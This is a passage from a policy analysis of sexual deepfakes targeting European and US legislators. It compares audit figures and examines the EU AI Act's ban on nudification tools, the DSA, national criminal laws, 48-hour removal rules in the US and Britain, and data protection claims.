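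A national law may also fail to deter offenders who live abroad. The audit recorded whether the victim's country had a law, but the law where the offender lives is the one that might deter him. Someone in another country who makes a fake image of a French legislator has little to fear from the French police. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes perpetrators who remain anonymous and platforms outside EU jurisdiction. Shultz and colleagues write that the sites on their list are often registered or hosted outside the EU. This explanation overlaps with the idea of an enforcement gap, but it has different consequences for policy. A government can fix a lack of effort by hiring more investigators, but they will achieve much less if the offenders or sites are in another country.

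Governments may also pass laws in response to abuse. In April, ARTE's *Can the EU stop the spread of deepfake porn?* (2026) described how a high-profile scandal had set off a public debate in Germany, and by the middle of the year the country had a draft law against digital violence. If this pattern is common, countries with laws will have started with more abuse than others. A law could then reduce exposure to the average, and a comparison at a single point in time would show no effect.

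These explanations don't show that the laws work, but together they make the result weak evidence either way. The result is still evidence against the hope that merely passing a ban would quickly leave a country's politicians much better protected than those in neighbouring countries. In October, Shultz and colleagues called such bans "important but ineffective" in a heading, treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. A better test would track new images in the same countries before and after a law, and also record prosecutions.

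### Why one in 14 does not compare with one in six

The two Agora studies found sexual deepfakes of women MEPs at more than twice the rate for women in national parliaments, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The MEP search covered 40 more domains. Since only 36 of the original 160 had produced any hits, a few productive additions could have raised the rate considerably. The searches were also more than two months apart, and in that time New York prosecutors seized eight domains on the earlier list. The national audit left out independents, whereas the MEP search included them. The two groups also differ in prominence, since some MEPs are former ministers and party leaders, while many members of large national parliaments are barely known outside their districts.

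The national and European figures for live depictions are much closer. At most one of the 38 national cases was a man, since the other eight exposed men had only leftover records. So 37 or 38 of about 1,890 women in the national audit had a live depiction, or 2%, compared with eight of about 276 women MEPs, or 3%. At the national rate, five or six women MEPs would be expected to have one, so chance could easily account for the difference. The gap is larger for women with only leftover records, who made up about 5% of women in the national audit and 14% of women MEPs.

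The rate for men also rose, from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Four male MEPs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the longer list, or the greater visibility of MEPs, would be expected to raise the rate for both sexes. The increase isn't evidence that abusers are especially interested in female MEPs.

### The 2024 study of the US Congress

In December 2024, almost two years before the Parliament study, the American Sunlight Project published a study of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress. The researchers built a custom search engine for 11 well-known deepfake sites and searched for members' first and last names, abbreviations and nicknames, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024). They found deepfakes of one man and 25 women, or about one in six congresswomen. The Parliament study later reported the same one-in-six figure.

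| Legislature | Search | Women exposed | Men exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2024 | 11 deepfake sites | 25, or 16% | 1 in 386 |
| EU national parliaments, July 2026 | 160 domains | 138, or 7.3% | 9, or 1 in 440 |
| European Parliament, September 2026 | 200 domains | 46, or about 17% | 4, or about 1 in 111 |

The two figures of one in six measure different things, because the American researchers counted members whom they described as depicted in sexual deepfakes, while most of the exposed women MEPs had no live depiction. Counting only those depicted, congresswomen in 2024 were several times as exposed as women in either European study. Much of the difference may be because American politicians are better known around the world and several of the largest public collections of deepfakes have closed since 2024.

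The announcement of the study, the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, reports 35,239 "mentions" of members, an average of more than 1,300 for each of the 26. Its subheading describes these as "tens of thousands of pieces" of abuse. A mention of a name is not necessarily a separate image, so the number of people is safer to quote.

The announcement also reports that women were 70 times more likely than men to be depicted. Dividing the share of women depicted (16%) by the share of men (one in 386) gives about 62, and the raw odds ratio is about 73, so the published number looks like an odds ratio, perhaps an adjusted one. Because only one man was depicted, a second would have cut the ratio roughly in half. The drop from 70 in Congress to 33 in Europe is therefore not evidence that the gap between the sexes is narrowing, or that it is smaller in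 Europe.

According to the announcement, the attacks were "indiscriminate except for their focus on gender", because party and home state made no significant difference. The Markup reports, however, that younger members were more likely to be targets. In Shultz's preliminary study of eight democracies, age predicted little. Findings on age, seniority and national law vary between studies, but women were much more exposed in all of them.

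The researchers told the offices of all 26 affected members of Congress about their findings, and soon afterwards, without a new law, the sites had removed all or nearly all of the imagery of most of them. The researchers could not explain why. They suggested that the removals might be a coincidence, or the result of legal letters or copyright claims, and wrote that women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a quick response. In Britain, the broadcaster Channel 4 had found 400 altered pictures of more than 30 prominent women politicians earlier that year, Amoakuh (2024) reported in *More than 30 female UK politicians targeted by deepfake porn campaign*. That count can't be compared with the others because it isn't a rate for Parliament as a whole.

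The American Sunlight Project used its findings to press for two bills, both of which had already passed the Senate. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, and the Take It Down Act would create criminal penalties and require platforms to remove the images. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Take It Down Act became law later that year, and TAB, the German parliament's office of technology assessment, dates the nationwide US rule on pornographic deepfakes to May 2025. The 2024 figures for Congress therefore predate the law. Repeating the search on the same sites would show more about what a law can do than comparing 27 countries in a single week, although some of those sites have since closed, which would complicate the result.

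## The case for banning nudification tools and enforcing the ban

Laws such as Italy's apply only after someone has spread a sexual deepfake. Supporters of the EU ban want governments to act earlier, against whoever supplies the tool. The MEP Michael McNamara said in a statement that victims had for too long been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that "now we are stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

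One argument for a ban is that taking a popular app off the market stops everyone who would have used it, whereas convicting a user stops only that person. Enforcement against the app also doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. A woman may not know that a fake nude of her exists, and if she does, she may not want to spend months in court over it. An authority can instead test the app on a consenting volunteer's photograph to see whether it produces a nude.

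In April, while the ban was still under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies how algorithms affect society, argued that national laws on digital sexual violence vary widely. It said a rule in the AI Act would close a gap by holding the suppliers and users of AI systems accountable.

The Agora study gives this view some support, because the gateway pages for 22 MEPs would be much less useful to an abuser if the tools they link to disappeared. But the ban does nothing about fake images already online, such as those of eight women MEPs.

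Supporters of the ban also say that passing it was not enough. Lena Schilling, who has found fake nudes of herself online, said a week before the ban began that without enforcement it was "nothing more than a scarecrow". The Brussels Times covered the October speech by Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, under a headline about the Parliament pressing governments to enforce the ban.

### Why supporters do not think a label is enough

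Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the ban in the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. She said that removing images after the harm is done, or being transparent about them, is "not nearly enough".

The AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50(2), require providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise the material as artificial. (A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name.) The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine for most large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,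 whichever is higher.

This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, the day the nudifier ban began to apply. MEPs had wanted a deadline of 2 November, according to the European Parliament's March press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

A provider can write the mark into the information stored with a file, or hide it in the image as a pattern too faint for people to notice. A screenshot usually loses the stored information, while a hidden pattern is harder to remove. Neither method directly informs viewers. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes a separate duty for those who use AI to make deepfakes to inform the people who see them. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes that the extra time for older systems did not extend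 to this duty.

Labels work best against fakes that do harm by deceiving people. A fake recording of a minister announcing a tax rise does harm if listeners believe it, so a clear label removes much of the harm. A sexual deepfake can do harm even when nobody believes it. People who saw users' public requests to Grok in January knew that the pictures were fake, but the pictures still humiliated the women in them.

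Marking still has some uses. Platforms could scan uploads for the marks, and a woman blackmailed with a fake that is passed off as a leaked photograph could use the mark to prove that the image is artificial. Both uses depend on the toolmaker having added the mark, and a toolmaker willing to ignore the ban has little reason to obey a marking rule that carries a lower fine.

### What the ban covers

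The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) prohibits placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The consent must be for "that generation or manipulation", so a woman who once posed for a nude photograph has not thereby agreed to an AI version of it.

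The European Parliament and Council explain the key terms in the recitals, the paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An image is realistic if it shows the person's face or body in a credible way, even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's own. Without this definition, an operator might argue that a picture with an invented body doesn't show the woman.

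The ban does not apply to realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, including many of the images that made Grok notorious. A chatbot that generates a picture of a stranger in a bikini against her will does not breach point (ba) unless the picture exposes, for example, her buttocks.

Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. The recitals give as examples changing a background, adding a heading and adjusting the brightness. Someone who uses AI to brighten a stolen nude photograph does not breach the ban, though sharing the photograph may be a crime under national law.

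A literal reading of this exception could allow face swaps, in which software puts a woman's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video. The swap exposes no more of the performer's body and doesn't change what she is doing, so an operator might claim that it isn't manipulation. The better reading is that the software generates a new video of an identifiable woman in a sexual act, which point (ba) also forbids, and that it makes this woman appear fully exposed when she was not exposed at all before.

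Point (bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It has no consent clause, but it allows for cases where national law recognises a right to handle such material, for instance when police investigate a crime or testers check whether a system complies with the ban.

### The tests for providers and users

On its own, point (ba) could outlaw almost any capable image generator, because a determined user might get it to undress someone in a picture. Article 5(1a) therefore limits when a provider is in breach. A provider is in breach if its system is intended to make the forbidden material.

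A system with a different purpose can still be illegal under a safeguards test. A regulator must show that the system's design, training or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The regulator must also show that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct observed or reported misuse.

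The recitals list possible safeguards, including removing unsuitable training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because this standard will rise as the technology improves, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

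The Parliament's March position exempted systems with "effective safety measures preventing users from creating such images". The final wording requires only measures that sufficiently reduce the risk, which is an easier standard to meet. In June, according to the European Parliament, McNamara said that MEPs had secured "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is a fair description of how the law treats apps built to undress people without their consent, but for other image generators the law is closer to a duty of care.

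The test is simpler for users, whom the AI Act calls deployers. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so someone who gets a nude image by accident does not break it. The European Parliament and Council make clear that the ban applies to a deployer who gets round the safeguards of a lawful system.

However, the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The definition plainly covers a man who sells fake nudes, but it may not cover one who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his private amusement, and he is probably the more typical user. Unless regulators or courts read the exclusion narrowly, the ban will work mainly against suppliers, and punishing private users will depend on criminal law.

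### Three cases

A website that invites visitors to upload a photograph of any woman and see her naked fails the purpose test. The provider cannot fix this with a better filter, because the site exists to produce the forbidden images. The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

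If the operator renamed the site a "virtual fitting room" and stopped advertising nudity, but the site still undressed anyone on request, it would probably fail the safeguards test instead. The operator could also claim to serve only consenting adults. Such a business can be legal, but the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A consent box ticked by the uploader would not provide that.

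A general chatbot with safeguards is a harder case. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests for pictures of a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get round the blocks. One successful workaround doesn't make the chatbot illegal, because the provider's safeguards have to be reasonable and adequate, not perfect. If the same workaround keeps working after researchers have reported it, the provider's position is much weaker, because it also has to correct known misuse.

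Grok is the obvious candidate for an early case because sexual deepfakes were found on its website months after X announced restrictions. If Grok still produces nude images of real people on request after 2 December, xAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this. The images from January cannot count as breaches because the ban did not yet apply.

Responsibility for an open-weight model can shift from the developer to someone who modifies it. Suppose someone takes an image model released with safeguards, retrains it to produce nudes of real people, and offers the result online. Köver writes that the modified system then counts as a new one, for which the person who modified it is liable. That person fails the purpose test. The original developer is probably safe if the change required significant technical work, but less so if an ordinary user could switch the safeguards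 off in a moment.

The ban is much harder to enforce against someone who modifies the model and keeps it on his own computer. He has not placed anything on the market, may not be a deployer, and would be difficult for an authority to find. Under the recitals, any corrective measures required of the original developer must be reasonable for the way the system is released, including as open source.

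It is also unclear whether the ban covers models that people share for download. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. In the July audit, Shultz found a legislator's likeness offered with a downloadable model. Whoever uploaded it might argue that a model alone is not a system. But the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss safeguards, which suggests that Parliament and Council did not want to leave such releases out of the ban.

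### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, the limit is whichever is lower. Small mid-caps, which have just outgrown that category, get the lower limit for breaches of the marking rule but not for breaches of the ban. This table uses invented turnovers to show the effect.

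| Provider | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

Large companies therefore have a strong reason to maintain their safeguards. A small nudifier business risks a fine of less than four weeks' revenue, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to take the product off the market would hurt it far more, if an authority could enforce it.

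### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU rules, enforce the ban against most dedicated nudifiers. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. According to Köver, it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its tasks, which cover much more than nudifiers.

Köver describes the Commission's AI Office as coordinating the national authorities. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office is also the sole supervisor of most systems for which the same company, or group of companies, developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore supervises Grok on X, while a national authority normally supervises a nudifier built on someone else's model.

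In its own cases, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to give it access to a system. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it finds a breach. If it finds one, it can order changes, fine the company and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from the company.

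Two provisions in the recitals could slow down a case against Grok. When AI is part of a very large platform, a review starts with the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Authorities may also use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office would therefore need the company's agreement to use evidence from the Commission's DSA investigation of X in a case under the ban.

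Victims can use the European Commission's online tool to complain about systems that the AI Office supervises. Individuals and organisations can also try to enforce the ban directly in court.

### What the MEPs' letters ask for

Schilling and Terry Reintke, co-chair of the Greens/EFA group, initiated the letter of 30 September that 119 MEPs supported. The leaders of the Social Democrats, the liberals and The Left backed it too. Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens, sets out what the signatories wanted from the Commission and the member states:

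- consistent enforcement of the ban from 2 December, with national authorities that monitor compliance and give victims somewhere to turn;
- firm use of the DSA against platforms and search engines, and faster progress in cases already open;
- rapid adoption into national law of the EU directive on violence against women.

Eight weeks later Schilling and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak organised a more pointed letter, backed by 81 MEPs from the Green, Left, liberal and Social Democratic groups. They asked the Commission to start investigating on 2 December, without waiting for complaints, and to check whether nudifiers were still being offered or advertised. They also wanted the Commission to extend its existing DSA proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to advertisements for such apps, and to open a new case against the company for failing to treat gender-based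 violence as a serious systemic risk. Van Sparrentak said that Meta was still earning money from the paid promotion of nudifiers. Finally, the MEPs asked for permanent funding for enforcement and victim support in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

The demand that the Commission act without waiting for complaints is realistic, since Article 75a expressly allows the AI Office to use its powers on its own initiative. But the Commission cannot take over every case, because national authorities are responsible for most dedicated nudifiers. Its main options against those apps are to press governments to act and to use its DSA powers over the platforms that carry or advertise them.

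Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), the press release on the second letter, quotes Schilling as saying that only Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not named an authority to enforce the ban. The deadline for doing so had passed on 2 August 2025, almost sixteen months earlier. The 81 MEPs wanted the Commission to threaten such countries with infringement proceedings, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice but often take years.

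The gap leaves an Austrian victim without a national regulator to complain to about most dedicated apps, and it makes a provider based in any of those three countries harder to deal with. It doesn't make nudifiers legal there, and authorities elsewhere can still act against a site available in their own markets.

### The first days of the ban

The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban only on the day the ban began to apply, and anyone may comment on them until 8 January 2027. They add to its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which it says are non-binding and leave the final interpretation to the Court of Justice. Authorities can recognise a website that sells fake nudes without guidelines, but they may well want them before deciding whether a chatbot's safeguards are adequate or whether a change to an open model is significant.

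By 3 December no authority appeared to have announced an investigation or a fine under the ban itself, and nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ban had been in force for only one day, which is too soon to judge it, although the operators had known since July when it would start.

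On 2 December, the Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps on their services. These requests are an early step and involve no finding of wrongdoing. For Meta, the request also falls short of the wider proceedings that the 81 MEPs had called for a week earlier.

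## The case for prosecuting offenders and setting removal deadlines

Criminal law can reach the private users whom the EU's ban on nudification tools may miss. A man who picks a woman, makes a fake nude of her and perhaps posts it is more to blame than the software. A ban on tools also achieves little against open-weight models, but the police can still charge someone for what he does with one on his own computer.

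Tech Policy Press' *How the AI deepfake boom is outpacing Europe's safeguards* reports that in many cases the victim knows the perpetrator. This is probably less common for MEPs, whose portraits anyone can download, than for students or office workers. Prosecution may therefore do more for ordinary women than for the politicians in Agora's study.

Convicting an offender does not remove the image from the internet, so supporters of removal deadlines want to give the victim a right to have the website take it down. She could use this right without knowing who made the image and without waiting for a trial.

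### What the EU directive covers

Directive (EU) 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise several kinds of online abuse. Unlike the AI Act, the directive works through national law, and governments have until 14 June 2027 to adopt the necessary rules. Hadja Lahbib, the EU's equality commissioner, believes weak prosecution reinforces a "dangerous normalisation" of such abuse, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and European Parliament take action to combat cyber-violence*.

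Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) makes it a crime to publish intimate material without the consent of the person shown. It also covers anyone who makes or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexual activity, and then publishes it. In both cases the conduct must be likely to cause serious harm, but a court can infer this from the circumstances, so the prosecutor need not show that the victim fell ill. Threatening to publish such material in order to coerce someone is also a crime. National law must set a maximum prison sentence of at least one year for these offences, though judges can impose less.

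The directive does not require countries to punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it. Publication means making the material potentially available to "a number of persons", so showing it to one friend may not count. Countries can go further, but a government that does only the minimum will leave much private use of nudifiers legal.

The directive may also fail to cover plain nudes. Its provision on manipulated material refers only to images of people who appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities", whereas a typical nudifier produces a picture of a woman standing naked. The provision on intimate material mentions intimate parts, but a defence lawyer could argue that the parts in a fake are not the woman's own. The directive's recitals refer to "sexualised images" and to AI, which favours a broader reading. National legislators could remove the doubt by naming fake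 nudes in their laws, as Parliament and Council did in the AI Act's ban.

The directive would apply very differently to the groups of MEPs in Agora's study. Whoever published the live depictions of eight women probably committed an offence of this kind, if the images showed sexual activity. A forum request for a fake could count as incitement, which countries must also punish, if the person making the request wanted the fake published. The gateway pages for 22 MEPs fit the directive less easily. Their operators supplied a portrait and a link but no fake image, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that they helped someone else commit the offence.

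A country can let its courts count it as an aggravating circumstance if the offender chose the victim because she was a public representative. This is optional, because it is one item on a list from which governments must adopt "one or more".

Governments must also let victims report these crimes online and submit evidence, and give police and prosecutors suitable expertise and tools. However, rape is the only crime for which the directive forbids countries to make an investigation or prosecution depend on the victim's complaint, so Italy can keep the complaint requirement in its deepfake law.

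### How national laws differ

Article 612-quater of Italy's criminal code, introduced in 2025, sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices. The material must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine, so a defendant might argue that the offence doesn't cover an openly labelled sexual deepfake.

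Italian prosecutors can act without a complaint when the offence is connected with another crime that needs no complaint, when the victim is incapable because of age or infirmity, or when the offence targets a public authority because of its functions. The last exception might help some politicians, but a court would have to decide whether an individual legislator counts as a public authority and whether the offender made a fake nude of her because of her office.

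French law is better suited to sexual deepfakes. Since May 2024, Article 226-8-1 of the French criminal code has made it a crime to show the public, or one other person, a sexual montage or AI-generated sexual content that uses someone's image or voice without consent. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, rising to three years and €75,000 for publication online. A clear label is a defence for other deepfakes, but not for sexual ones. Like the Italian offence, the French one applies only once someone shares the content.

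Germany's law against digital violence was still a draft in mid-2026. The justice ministry's 2023 outline focused on civil remedies. It would have made it easier for victims to get a court order to identify the person behind an account, and let courts suspend accounts used for repeated attacks. Identifying the offender is often the hardest part of a case, so these powers could matter as much as longer sentences.

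Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation, lists Germany with France and Spain among countries that have specific offences for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that Germany lacks an adequate legal framework. Both can be right, because Germany punishes some intimate-image abuse, such as upskirting, but did not write those offences for AI fakes. Other countries still rely on general privacy or defamation law. In Greece, criminal law is largely limited to "revenge pornography", the researcher Anastasia Karagianni says in an interview, *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe* (Balueva and Karagianni, 2026).

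Britain, outside the EU, has gone further and made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. The new offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. Prosecutors can act before an image has spread, and a request on a forum can be an offence even if nobody fulfils it.

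Volt Europa's *Ending digital violence* (2025), an opinion article by Nina Hamann for the pan-European party, recommends this model to EU governments. Hamann also cites South Korea, where police officers are trained to recognise sexual deepfakes, as proof that enforcement is possible, but she gives no figures for how many offenders the Korean police catch. A law against creating sexual deepfakes is still hard to enforce against a man who never shares his images, but it allows the police to act if they find the images while investigating something else.

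### The first sentence under the US law

The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that an Ohio court handed down the first sentence under the act in September 2026, sending a man to prison for 15 years. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. He had sent threats and sexual images to women, who reported him.

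The man's sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a single deepfake of a politician, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The act's maximum sentence for a deepfake of an adult is two years.

The police could identify the offender in this case because he had contacted his victims directly, which is much less likely when a stranger posts a fake of an MEP on an offshore site. He kept harassing the women after the first charges and his release, and stopped only when the authorities locked him up, so imprisonment protected his victims after the threat of it had failed to.

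### Denmark's right over one's own likeness

In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. If someone shared one without their consent, they could demand its removal and seek compensation without having to prove a crime. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and parody and satire would be exempt.

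A woman shown in a sexual deepfake would have less to prove, because she would not have to show that the image was likely to cause serious harm, that it deceived anyone, or that it showed a particular sexual act. She would also have a claim of her own. At present, the copyright in an official portrait usually belongs to the photographer or the institution, so she may be unable to use the copyright complaint procedures that websites already have.

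However, someone has to bring the claim, and a Danish judgment is of limited use against an unknown operator abroad. The proposal covers only sharing, so it would not stop a man from making an image for himself. It would probably work best against known platforms that want to obey the law, which are also the most likely to act on an ordinary complaint.

### How notice and action works under the DSA

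The DSA already gives anyone in the EU a way to demand the removal of a sexual deepfake. Article 16 applies to hosting services of every size:

1. The victim, or anyone else who has found the image, sends the host a notice with its exact web address and an explanation of why it is illegal. The notice normally includes the sender's name and email address, and a statement that it is made in good faith.
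2. The host confirms that it has received the notice.
3. The host decides what to do in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It may use software for this, but it must tell the sender.
4. The host informs the sender of its decision and of the ways to challenge it. If the host removes the image, it must normally give the uploader its reasons.
5. If the host refuses, the sender can complain to the national regulator or go to court. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaints procedure and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement.

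Liability rules put pressure on the host. A host is normally not liable for illegal material posted by its users if it does not know about it. A precise notice can give it that knowledge, provided that a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" or it may lose its protection. This works reasonably well against a company that has money and a reputation to lose. A deepfake site operator who posts the images himself is not a neutral host and has no such protection, but that makes little difference if nobody can find him.

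The DSA has no fixed deadline because the same procedure covers all illegal content, from counterfeit shoes to threats of murder. A host can recognise some of it at a glance, but may need to investigate the facts behind a defamation complaint. Under the recitals, notices about NCII should be handled rapidly, while other material may need more or less time. These differences are a good reason not to set one deadline for all illegal content, but a weaker reason not to set one for sexual deepfakes. The EU already has a deadline for terrorist content, which hosts must remove within one hour under a 2021 regulation, although that hour starts with an order from a public authority rather than a complaint from a user.

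Karagianni argues that the DSA focuses mainly on how platforms manage risk and offers victims too little. She wants faster removal and better support across borders. The 2024 directive should help somewhat, because it also requires countries to let their authorities issue binding removal orders. An order has more force than a notice but, like a notice, has no 48-hour limit.

### The 48-hour rules in the United States and Britain

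Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, identify the image, provide contact details and state in good faith that she did not consent. The law covers services including websites, apps, social media, messaging and gaming, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

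The British Parliament adopted its own 48-hour rule in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The rule applies to search services as well as platforms. According to *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Winston Taylor, services must have proportionate systems designed to remove reported images as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at the latest. Because the duty is to have such systems, one late removal may not be a breach. The American law is stricter on this point, since each violation can bring a separate penalty.

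| | EU, DSA | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a report | None fixed | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Identical copies | No express duty to search for them | Reasonable efforts to find and remove them | Included in the duty |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide turnover | $53,088 per violation | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
| Position in 2026 | In force | In force since May | Enacted in April; no timetable by late July |

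The last row matters because Shultz and colleagues write in their October brief that American and British rules "now require" removal within 48 hours. That was premature for Britain, at least as a description of day-to-day enforcement. Ofcom (2023) left the new duties out of the timetable in its implementation plan, last updated on 28 July 2026, and promised further news in due course.

A removal deadline doesn't prevent copies, since a website may remove the reported picture on time while another user posts it again. In the US, it is unclear what counts as a reasonable effort to find known identical copies, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Orrick. The British government wants victims to have to report an image only once. Under its plans, several platforms would remove the image together and then automatically delete it whenever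 somebody tried to upload it again.

This relies on hash matching, in which software turns an image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of new uploads. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so it can also catch near-identical copies. Ofcom finalised measures on hash matching for intimate images in May, separately from the 48-hour duty. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. But a nudifier can turn the same portrait into a new picture with a different fingerprint, so hash matching will mostly stop known fakes from recirculating rather than prevent new ones.

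The new British act also creates ways to spare victims some of the work of getting images removed, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The government can appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images on a victim's behalf, and can set up a register of images that services must remove. A person who fails to comply with a final Ofcom decision on intimate images commits a crime. Courts can also order offenders to delete images. Much of the detail still depends on further regulations.

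### What the first months of enforcement show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wrote to at least 15 leading companies on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the deadline. On 19 May, it announced the start of enforcement and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no procedure for making them (FTC, 2026). The next day it warned a dozen unnamed companies that they appeared not to be complying, though it made no formal finding. Federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people under the act's criminal provisions.

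The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives a penalty of $53,088 per violation, which is small for a large platform. But a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million if each counted as a violation. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) again encouraged victims to complain if 48 hours had passed without a removal or a response. No case against a platform appears to have become public by early December, so it is not yet clear how large the penalties will be in practice.

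Measuring how often platforms meet the deadline would require the number of valid requests and the share that platforms answered within 48 hours, preferably broken down by platform size. Letters and arrests do not provide these figures. During the April debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to the British bill that would have required services to record and publish the proportion of content they remove within 48 hours. Without such data, the American rule shows that a legislature can set a deadline, but not yet that the deadline makes images disappear faster.

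Even then, the figures would need careful reading, because a platform could reach a high removal rate by deleting lawful material along with the abuse. Critics of the American act have raised this risk from the start.

### The data protection route

Victims can also bring a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), regardless of national criminal law or whether the image counts as pornography. A recognisable picture of an MEP is personal data, even if software generated the body. Anyone who publishes it needs a lawful basis, such as her consent. Shultz and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes also violate Article 9, which prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including data about a person's sex life, unless an exception applies.

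EU rules on sensitive data may cover sexual deepfakes even though a fake contains no information about the victim's real sex life. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied those rules to an advertisement that falsely offered sexual services with a woman's photographs and telephone number. Its *Russmedia* judgment held that the online marketplace had to identify such advertisements before publication and check whether the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. Because the case concerned a marketplace, it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to other sites that host users' content. If courts apply it broadly, data protection law could require checks before an image appears, which a system of notices cannot do.

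The GDPR may also be the best of these laws for dealing with gateway pages. Shultz and colleagues consider it unlawful to combine an MEP's biography, photographs and social media links with a link to a nudifier. A claim on this basis does not require proof that a fake image exists. Publishing an official portrait to inform voters is a very different purpose from offering it as material for abuse, even if the operator replies that the biography and portrait were already public.

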